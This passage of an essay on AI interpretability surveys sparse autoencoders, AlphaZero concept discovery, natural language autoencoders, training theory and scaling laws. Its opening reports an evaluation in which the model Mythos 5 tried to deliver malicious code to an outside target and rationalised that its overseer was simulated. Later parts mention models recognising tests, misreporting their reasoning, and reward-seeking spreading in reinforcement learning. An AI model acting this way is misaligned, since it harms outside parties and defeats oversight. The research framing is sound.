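In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, using evidence that did not support this. For instance, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued fifteen kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology, and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish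 its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

This study also did not test the persona selection model, and its results give mixed support for using human psychology to predict the Assistant's behaviour. Predictions based on the Assistant's stated beliefs and considerate tone would have been badly wrong, while comparing it to an ambitious employee making excuses would have worked better. But that comparison is easy to choose after seeing the results. People are considerate, ambitious, candid and self-deceiving at different times, so nearly any behaviour will resemble some person's. Comparing the Assistant to a person is useful only if we can say in advance which kind of person to expect.

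An explanation that relies less on human psychology also fits. Training may have taught Mythos 5 to answer questions about harm well and to pursue long technical tasks relentlessly, without giving it a single belief that governs both. Järviniemi and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that safety training carried over to direct questions better than to difficult tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a harmless version of the same split when it said it had added numbers by carrying the one but had used another method.

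Results from newer models don't settle the matter. The team also ran 100 other simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The lower rates may reflect a better character, as Marks and colleagues might hope, or a better ability to recognise tests. The later Anthropic models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs.

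The replays recorded what the models did and wrote, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that they have no sure way to verify a model's answers or its written reasoning. Researchers could go further with a causal intervention. They could find the activations that distinguish a real maintainer from a simulated one when Mythos 5 answers the question, and check whether the same pattern is present while it prepares the attack. If the pattern is present and strengthening it doesn't change what the model does, the model has the information and doesn't act on it. If the pattern is missing, the model may have formed the belief only because it was asked.

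## Experiments that start from the model's own structure

Researchers who search a model for desperation have already decided that it is worth looking for. The bottom-up alternative is to let an algorithm divide up the activations without starting from a list of human states. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

### Features without labels

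A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each f, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature. Training minimises

(squared error of the sum) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The penalty, whose weight λ the researchers choose, pushes most of the strengths to zero, so each text activates only a few features. The autoencoder can learn many more directions than h has coordinates, which fits the superposition hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features in this way from models with billions of parameters.

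The autoencoder is trained without labels for which texts are about Texas, but the penalty builds in the assumption that the model's real units are directions of which only a few are active at once. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and red triangles come up often in its training text. The penalty for describing a red triangle at (1, 1) is 2λ if the autoencoder uses one direction for "red", (1, 0), and another for "triangle", (0, 1), but only 1.41λ if it uses a single direction for "red triangle", (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder may therefore learn a combined feature that the model doesn't use.

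Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some features never become active, and others duplicate one another. A broad feature may fail to respond where a narrower one already does. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers can also divide the same activations differently, which makes it harder to claim that the result is the model's own structure.

The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model has to label them from the texts that activate them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that tools like these "don't speak for themselves". Human judgement therefore comes back in at this stage, and again when researchers grade the result. Researchers commonly grade even unsupervised methods by whether the features have clear, readable labels, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).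 A feature that responded reliably to something people have no word for would get a poor grade, just as a badly constructed feature would.

A good label doesn't show that the network uses a feature. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others on simple artificial languages, in which autoencoder features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed.

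### Distinctions without human names

Pierucci and colleagues are mainly interested in what such grading might throw away. They call the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses M. The part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts is H, and the remainder is

X = M \ H.

They call the members of X xeno-representations. If any of these are important, they matter for safety, because evaluators can test only for dangers they can name, such as deception or power-seeking, and a model might act on a distinction that fits none of those categories.

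Researchers have found almost nothing but familiar concepts inside models. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen aliens, and answer that researchers have mostly searched with human labels. This reasonable answer makes the lack of known xeno-representations weaker evidence that none exist, but it is not evidence that they do.

The paper also uses a counting argument to claim that if a model has infinitely many possible internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. A description is a finite string of symbols from ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, and all such strings can be listed in order of length. A property is any subset of the possible states, and by Cantor's theorem, no list can include every subset of an infinite set. Real networks have finitely many states, but N states still give 2ᴺ properties,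 most of which would need impractically long descriptions.

The mathematics is correct but applies to almost anything. A weather station that records temperature and humidity as whole numbers from 0 to 255 has 65,536 possible states, and so 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ properties, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, the number of texts up to 1,000 characters long has only about 2,000 digits. Nearly all of the station's properties are therefore too complicated to describe in 1,000 characters, but they are arbitrary collections of readings that the station never uses, and nobody would conclude from them that it has concepts beyond human understanding.

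Pierucci and colleagues accept this point about networks. They say that most of the properties they count are arbitrary cuts or noise, and that whether a trained model uses any that people can't express is an empirical question. The argument may be even weaker than that, because a trained network is a program of finite length and they allow code as a description. One could therefore describe anything the network computes by quoting the relevant weights. People might not understand that description, but we can't find out how often that happens by counting strings.

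Their proposed experiments are more useful. A candidate for a xeno-representation should meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- The available methods of labelling give weak or unstable descriptions of it, even though the structure itself is stable.

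They also recommend comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size, and testing the effect on new data with a procedure fixed in advance. These precautions matter because odd geometry is easy to find. Any two activation patterns have a midpoint, even those for concepts as unrelated as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but the midpoint is meaningful only if the model uses it.

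There is no confirmed case, and the paper's examples, such as the "echoid" and the "syntactic braid", are hypothetical. The echoid would make distant parts of a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say people could describe it completely, so it doesn't seem to meet their own definition.

Poor labels are also the hardest condition to interpret, because a better label may exist that nobody has tried. Before *The Discrete-Log Clock*, for example, a researcher could easily have concluded that the apparent disorder in multiplication networks was foreign to human thought.

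### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that machines have unfamiliar concepts, and that people can learn them, comes from the chess program AlphaZero. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concepts it has did not come from imitation. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to read many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero probably has these concepts because it faced the same problem as people. This supports using human concepts as a first template even for a system that has learned nothing from people.

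In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something that the weaker one had missed.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible sequences of moves and replies. For each position, the team took the sequence AlphaZero preferred and some clearly worse ones, and recorded the activations at each step. They then searched for a direction v, with as many of its entries as possible at zero, such that

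v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so v represents something that the better plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way. No human label enters the calculation.

This produced many directions that fitted only one position or repeated something already known. The team therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

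A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. The team checked whether they could reconstruct each concept's direction more accurately from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on grandmasters' games. Passing this test shows that a concept is more closely tied to the positions AlphaZero reaches than to those people reach, but it can't show that no player has ever had the idea.

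Four grandmasters then tried to learn the survivors. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and different players got different concepts. They solved a first set, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores are anonymous, and a correct answer means AlphaZero's move:

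| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four participants' score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that it involved only four people and about a hundred puzzles.

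A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group like the student network's. Players who studied random AlphaZero positions might also have improved, just by learning to expect slow, strange moves and without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this experienced already look for non-obvious ideas.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first put it where Black would be tempted to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, which in one continuation makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none out of four to two out of four.

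Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero seems to combine them in a new way. Schut and colleagues offer a rough description of this concept but admit that it isn't immediately clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. To understand it better, they measured how closely it related to concepts that already had human labels, such as "space", so the analysis again relied on those labels.

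Not every lesson worked. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues describe a player who rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could try to keep extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space.

If the other players did learn the concepts, they can use ideas that nobody has managed to put into words. This doesn't fit neatly into Pierucci and colleagues' division between H and X, because a grandmaster can grasp after a few hours of study a concept that most people can't understand. The boundary therefore depends on the person and how much they have practised.

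The study would be harder to repeat on a language model. AlphaZero's search supplies pairs of better and worse plans, and its choice of move gives every puzzle a definite answer. Researchers studying a language model's motives would rarely have such pairs or a definite answer.

### New words for a model's concepts

Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, has also argued that researchers should coin new words for such concepts (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*). The paper's example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well. The familiar label encourages people to assume that the neuron tracks what they mean by sentiment. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that what the neuron tracks probably differs from this in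 ways they haven't discovered.

Researchers can also create new words for a model to respond to. Hewitt and colleagues added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google language model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. Two of their words each taught the model a human concept. One made it much better at writing answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 when it had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, and even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of success. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The second word raised Gemma's chances considerably.

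A third word was meant to communicate in the other direction, from the model to people. The team had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused. The word helped the team see that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. That finding is easy to state in ordinary English, so the experiment illustrates how a new word might work but doesn't establish a need for one.

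A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), reports a stranger example. Researchers trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms, and its suggestions included "lack". They call such a word a machine-only synonym if it affects the model as intended but makes little sense to people. The experiment was informal, and "lack" is close enough to "brief" that it need not reflect an alien concept. But the result suggests that everyday words may have associations for a model that human readers would miss.

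### Translating activations into English

Two methods from 2026 try to get words directly from activations. One is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One receives a list of activations and writes a short text about it. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, and the usual score is

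1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A score of 0 means no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts suggested that it had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, the text for a half-written couplet mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. The team edited the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead.

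However, a text can score well on reconstruction without being true, or even readable. The texts read as English partly because the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised them for drifting too far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the texts often get details wrong. For example, a text might name a particular king when the original mentioned only the dynasty.

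An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much this matters by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and changing the summaries that Claude wrote at the start. When Claude was asked to make every statement false, the resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were still wrong by the end. The normal one's claims were right only 7.6% of the time, down from 21% before the reward-based training began. The larger autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better, but while 64% of its claims about themes were correct, only 24% of those about details were.

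False text could plausibly produce a good reconstruction in two ways. First, the texts usually end by quoting the last word of the original, and that quotation was generally correct even in the false version. An autoencoder that wrote only this final part still scored 0.67. Second, the false statements may work as a code. If Claude writes different false statements about recipes than about football, the second model can learn to identify the subject from them. Pierucci and colleagues cite a similar result from Lee, Cho and Kiela, who rewarded AI agents for completing a shared task. The agents began by communicating in human language, but their messages drifted away from it while remaining useful to them.

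Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings had the same weakness. A language model is a very powerful translator, and a high score can reflect what the translators have learned to do together. Training does remove some errors, but a false statement that helps the reconstruction may remain. In a test described in the Alignment Forum post, every summary was given an extra sentence about the need to destroy Carthage. The sentence soon disappeared because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

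Translation could therefore hide a xeno-representation in two ways. Between 20% and 40% of the variation in the activations is missing from the reconstruction, and an untranslatable concept could be in the missing part. The text could also encode the concept in what looks like an ordinary, slightly inaccurate remark. The autoencoder produces English for every activation and cannot indicate when English is inadequate. To find such concepts, researchers could start with activations that the autoencoder repeatedly reconstructs badly and test whether changing them affects the model.

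It is easier to see what the other method, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues, leaves out. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input. As Pierucci and colleagues explain, the lens finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space, and it covers only part of what goes on inside the model. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced an improved version of the lens in October.

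People may be able to understand activity outside J-space. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it gave a false account of its method, but researchers easily described the features it used. The lens measures only what a model can report, which is different from what people can understand.

### The dispute over small parts

Some researchers doubt that it is worth starting from a model's parts. In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that a system with so many interacting parts may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended top-down work on larger patterns. Hendrycks had helped to develop one such approach in *Representation Engineering*.

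Hewitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, noting that even a complete map of the connections in the worm *C. elegans* has not explained how its nervous system works. They recommend working at a level between circuits and behaviour, with concepts general enough to reuse but precise enough to be informative.

These are good arguments against aiming for a complete catalogue, but weaker ones against studying parts to answer a particular question. Researchers didn't need a full map of Llama 3.1 8B to find the 28 neurons on which its addition depends so heavily. However, much of the evidence from language models is still about simple tasks, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that arithmetic is unusually easy to compress.

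In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to more pragmatic aims. It would choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks that stand in for them. Others, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, continued to defend the goal of full understanding. Work on sparse autoencoders also continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described preliminary work on a version that uses averages over a whole turn of conversation.

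A practical task gives interpretability something like the test that flying machines had. It can show that a method helps, but not that the method's explanations are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents that had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. The autoencoders produce many false statements, but they can evidently still help an investigator who checks what they produce. It would be much riskier to rely on the same statements as proof that a model has no bad intentions.

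In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and the ambitious aims as two of six orientations in the field. The others include studying how models learn and getting models to interpret themselves. They ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is not clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and that experiments could refute. The AlphaZero study partly met the second requirement, because the grandmasters might not have improved.

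## Mathematical laws of training as a source of principles

An engineer who knows aerodynamics can predict the lift of a wing that nobody has built. AI researchers have a few results of this kind, nearly all of them about how networks train. Simon and colleagues argue that these results are the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict how a network's weights, representations and performance change during training. They see five kinds of evidence for it:

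- Researchers can solve the equations of training exactly for some simplified networks.
- Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones. Physicists derive the gas law PV = nRT for infinitely many particles, and it still works well for the air in a tyre.
- Simple formulas fit some overall measurements, such as how a model's error falls as developers train it with more computing power.
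- Researchers can separate the effects of many training settings from the rest of the process.
- The same behaviour turns up in networks with different designs and tasks.

The fourth kind includes the closest thing AI has to the Reynolds number, which Ellington used to work out how fast his mechanical hawkmoth should flap. Developers have to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A method called the maximal update parameterization lets them find good settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. This makes the two networks train in a similar way, but they may still learn different procedures.

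Simon and colleagues suggest that learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and interpretability is its biology. On this view, theorists would predict coarse averages, such as a network's error over all its inputs, and interpretability researchers would find out which parts of a particular network produce its behavior. Simon and colleagues don't want a theory that covers everything, which they compare to a map as detailed as the world.

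### The order in which a network learns

The deep linear network is one of the cases that researchers can solve. Ordinary networks have a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without these steps, the network just multiplies its input by one table of weights after another:

f(x) = W_L … W₂ W₁ x.

A single table could do the same job, but a network with several layers learns differently, because the best change to one layer depends on the others. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for this learning process in 2014.

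In the smallest case, there is one pattern to learn, of strength s, and two layers with one weight each, a and b. The network's estimate of the pattern is u = a × b, and its error is ½(s − u)². Training changes a at the rate b(s − u) and b at the rate a(s − u). If both weights start at the same small value, these combine into

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The estimate grows slowly while u is near zero, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches s. If it starts at u₀, its value at time t is

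u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st)).

Because s appears in the exponent, the network learns strong patterns much sooner than weak ones.

Under the right conditions, a larger network learns several patterns at once, and each follows this equation independently. Suppose it has to learn some facts about a robin, a salmon, a rose and an oak. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. The robin flies, the salmon swims, the rose has petals and the oak has acorns. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits these facts into independent patterns. The strongest is the average of all four (2.65), followed by the difference between animals and plants (1.73). The difference between the two animals has a strength of 1, as does the difference between the two plants. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the network learns them in this order:

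| Training time | Average of all four | Animal or plant | Robin or salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

At time 3, the network has learned that roses don't fly, but not yet that salmon don't. If 1 means that something flies and 0 that it doesn't, its estimates are 0.63 for the robin, 0.34 for the salmon and 0.01 for the rose. The equation therefore predicts that the network will mistakenly give one animal the properties of another. Saxe and colleagues later used the same mathematics to model how children learn categories. If they are right, people and networks share this principle, and it doesn't require their parts to be similar.

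The equation predicts when the network will learn to tell a robin from a salmon, but not which neurons will carry the distinction. That depends on the random starting weights. Even in the smallest case, a final estimate of 2.65 could come from two weights of 1.63 or, with a less balanced start, from weights of 5.3 and 0.5. So interpretability researchers would have work to do even on a network whose training has an exact solution.

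The exact solution also needs specially chosen starting weights, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and extremely small training steps. Ordinary networks don't meet these conditions, but Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which such networks also learned simpler functions before more complex ones. Smaller starting weights, more layers and more noise in training all seem to strengthen this tendency.

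### Similar learning, different insides

Theory can also help researchers judge whether a network is likely to contain learned features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a "student" network with 200 neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. The researchers multiply the student's output by a number they choose. When that number is 0.1, the student's weights grow and cluster around the directions the teacher uses. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, although the student's error still falls.

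Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". A lazy network learns by making tiny changes to a large number of existing random features. A researcher who looked inside the rich student would find the teacher's directions, but the lazy student would look roughly as it did before training. Theorists can accurately predict how well lazy networks perform without identifying any learned features, so predicting performance accurately doesn't mean anyone has found a mechanism.

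Simon and colleagues mention evidence from 2023 and 2025 that further training of language models is close to lazy. This would fit the persona selection model, in which post-training mostly reuses what the network has already learned. But developers now do much more reinforcement learning, which may change the network's representations more.

### Is a theory possible?

One doubt about learning mechanics is that a large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which seem hopeless to track one by one. Simon and colleagues agree, but reply that physicists had the same problem with the particles in a gas and solved it by describing the particles in bulk.

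The solved cases may also be too simple, as Simon and colleagues partly concede. Lazy networks can't learn new features, an important ability of real networks, and the more realistic models each capture only one aspect of learning. They reply that physicists also started with simple cases, such as the hydrogen atom, and learned from them what to look for elsewhere. Theory may still play little part in building AI, but engineers also built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics.

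The hardest problem may be describing the data. We could calculate the strength of each pattern in the robin and salmon example because there were only four things to learn about. Nobody has a comparable description of all human writing, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data have "defied simple characterization". They also expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted networks. The networks that researchers understand in most detail are often small or handcrafted, although theorists have had some success with modular addition.

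### Do different networks end up alike?

A principle about what networks learn will be useful only if different networks learn similar things. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they grow, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

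Their reason is that pictures and text both reflect events in the same world. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains, Huh and colleagues describe a network in which multiplying the representations of two events gives their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of scenes, they would occur together by chance in 0.01%. If they occur together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is about 3.9. A network trained on videos and one trained on stories could both learn this number.

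*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* nevertheless rejects the idea as unclear. Huh and colleagues say that representations converge towards the probability distribution of events in the world, but a distribution is not a representation. One could fix the claim by saying that networks converge towards the same representation of the distribution. Whether they do has to be measured, and the measurements turned out to have problems too.

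Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of coordinates in a representation. A popular measure, centered kernel alignment, compares how two networks' activations vary over the same n inputs. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with d coordinates each, the score should be zero but comes to about

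d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 coordinates and 0.80 for 4,000. Real activations are less random, so the effect is usually smaller, but it can still make wider networks look more alike.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

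To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data. If they are comparing representations of pictures and captions, they match each picture with the wrong caption and calculate the similarity again. After many shuffles, they choose a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds. A score s below τ becomes zero, and a higher one becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ).

For example, if τ is 0.80, a score of 0.85 falls to 0.25. When researchers report the best match between layers, they must also take the best match in each shuffle.

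After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. But the networks still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours, even between pictures and text. This measure was less vulnerable to begin with, because unrelated networks will agree on only about 1% of an input's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 inputs, whatever their width. The networks did not agree on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

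This is enough for some shared principles, though they may be modest. A researcher who finds that one model places "desperate" near "afraid" has some reason to expect the same in another model, but should probably not expect the wider geometry to match. Similar training data could also explain some of the agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against inferring a single underlying reality from such similarities, and suggests studying how representations help with a task. This would require interventions, because two networks can group the same things together but use the groups differently.

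Even strong convergence between networks would not favour human templates. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could converge on a distinction that people cannot express.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict its data very well without learning the law behind them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict accurately where the planets would go next. The paths followed Newton's law of gravity,

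F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To test whether the model had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet and looked at how it filled in the rest. The examples were too few to settle the answers, so the model's predictions depended on what it had learned earlier. (They call this method an inductive bias probe, because it measures which kinds of answer a model tends to give.) A model that had learned to represent orbits in terms of mass and distance should have done the new task easily. When the team searched for a formula that summarised the model's predictions, they got one that looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The model behaved as if it had learned shortcuts that worked only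 for predicting paths.

This is less surprising given that astronomers could predict orbits before Newton. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far away as the Earth takes eight years to go round. Newton's law also gives eight years, but it gives the force as well: the Sun pulls on each kilogram of that planet a sixteenth as hard as it pulls on each kilogram of the Earth. A model that has to predict only the path may never need the force. The difference between the two laws would matter in a new situation, such as a rocket firing its engine.

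The experiment is good evidence against inferring a principle from accurate predictions. It is weaker evidence that the model contained nothing like Newton's law, since the model might have stored something equivalent in a form that the extra training didn't use. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to rule that out.

### When a scaling law meets a new method

Scaling laws in AI resemble Kepler's laws more than Newton's. They are formulas fitted to measurements of many models, and they predict how well a model will do without explaining how it works. They usually predict pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss for a text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half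 would have a loss of about 0.69.

A typical scaling law has the form

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.05 for language models. With that value, ten times as much computation removes 11% of the loss that is still removable. If this part starts at 1, successive tenfold increases bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71, so each step gains less than the one before.

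Recent figures from OpenAI show the opposite. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the research group METR, analyses 13 of these losses, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

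This is consistent with scaling laws, because A and α apply only to a given way of training. Better methods can give a company a new curve, much as a better wing changes the numbers in a lift formula. But the figures show that an old curve can predict future results poorly when methods are changing.

The cause of the change is also unclear. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the pace may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample was small. A single curve isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, just as the Wrights couldn't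 tell from a disappointing glider which number in their formula was wrong.

Even an accurate forecast of the loss would leave out much of what people want to know about a model. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved a great deal. Most of that progress came from post-training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. The loss therefore could not have shown that o3 increasingly sided with its grader during reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety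 writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Which habits spread during reinforcement learning

A law covering reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, would be more useful for safety. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to help developers find and remove the training pressures that make harmful traits spread.

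A simple formula from evolutionary biology illustrates how selection can spread a trait. If p is the share of a model's answers that show the trait, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the average reward for answers with the trait and r₀ the average for answers without it. The trait spreads if it tends to earn more reward.

The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In an invented example, one trick earns an extra 0.5 in a single environment, while working out what the grader rewards earns an extra 0.2 everywhere. If all the training takes place in that one environment, the trick has the advantage. If the training is spread evenly over ten environments, the trick earns an average of only 0.05, while the general strategy still earns 0.2. If each strategy is considered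 separately and starts at 1% of answers, the formula gives about 4% for the trick after 30 units of training and about 80% for the general strategy. Developers might have good reasons to make training more varied, but doing so could encourage reward-seeking.

This sort of principle applies whatever mechanism produces the trait. A model could seek reward because it plays a character like the cynical student, or because it has learned a rule unlike anything human. Selection would favour both if they earned the same reward. Researchers can therefore use the framework before they know whether the persona account is right, but they can't use it to answer that question.

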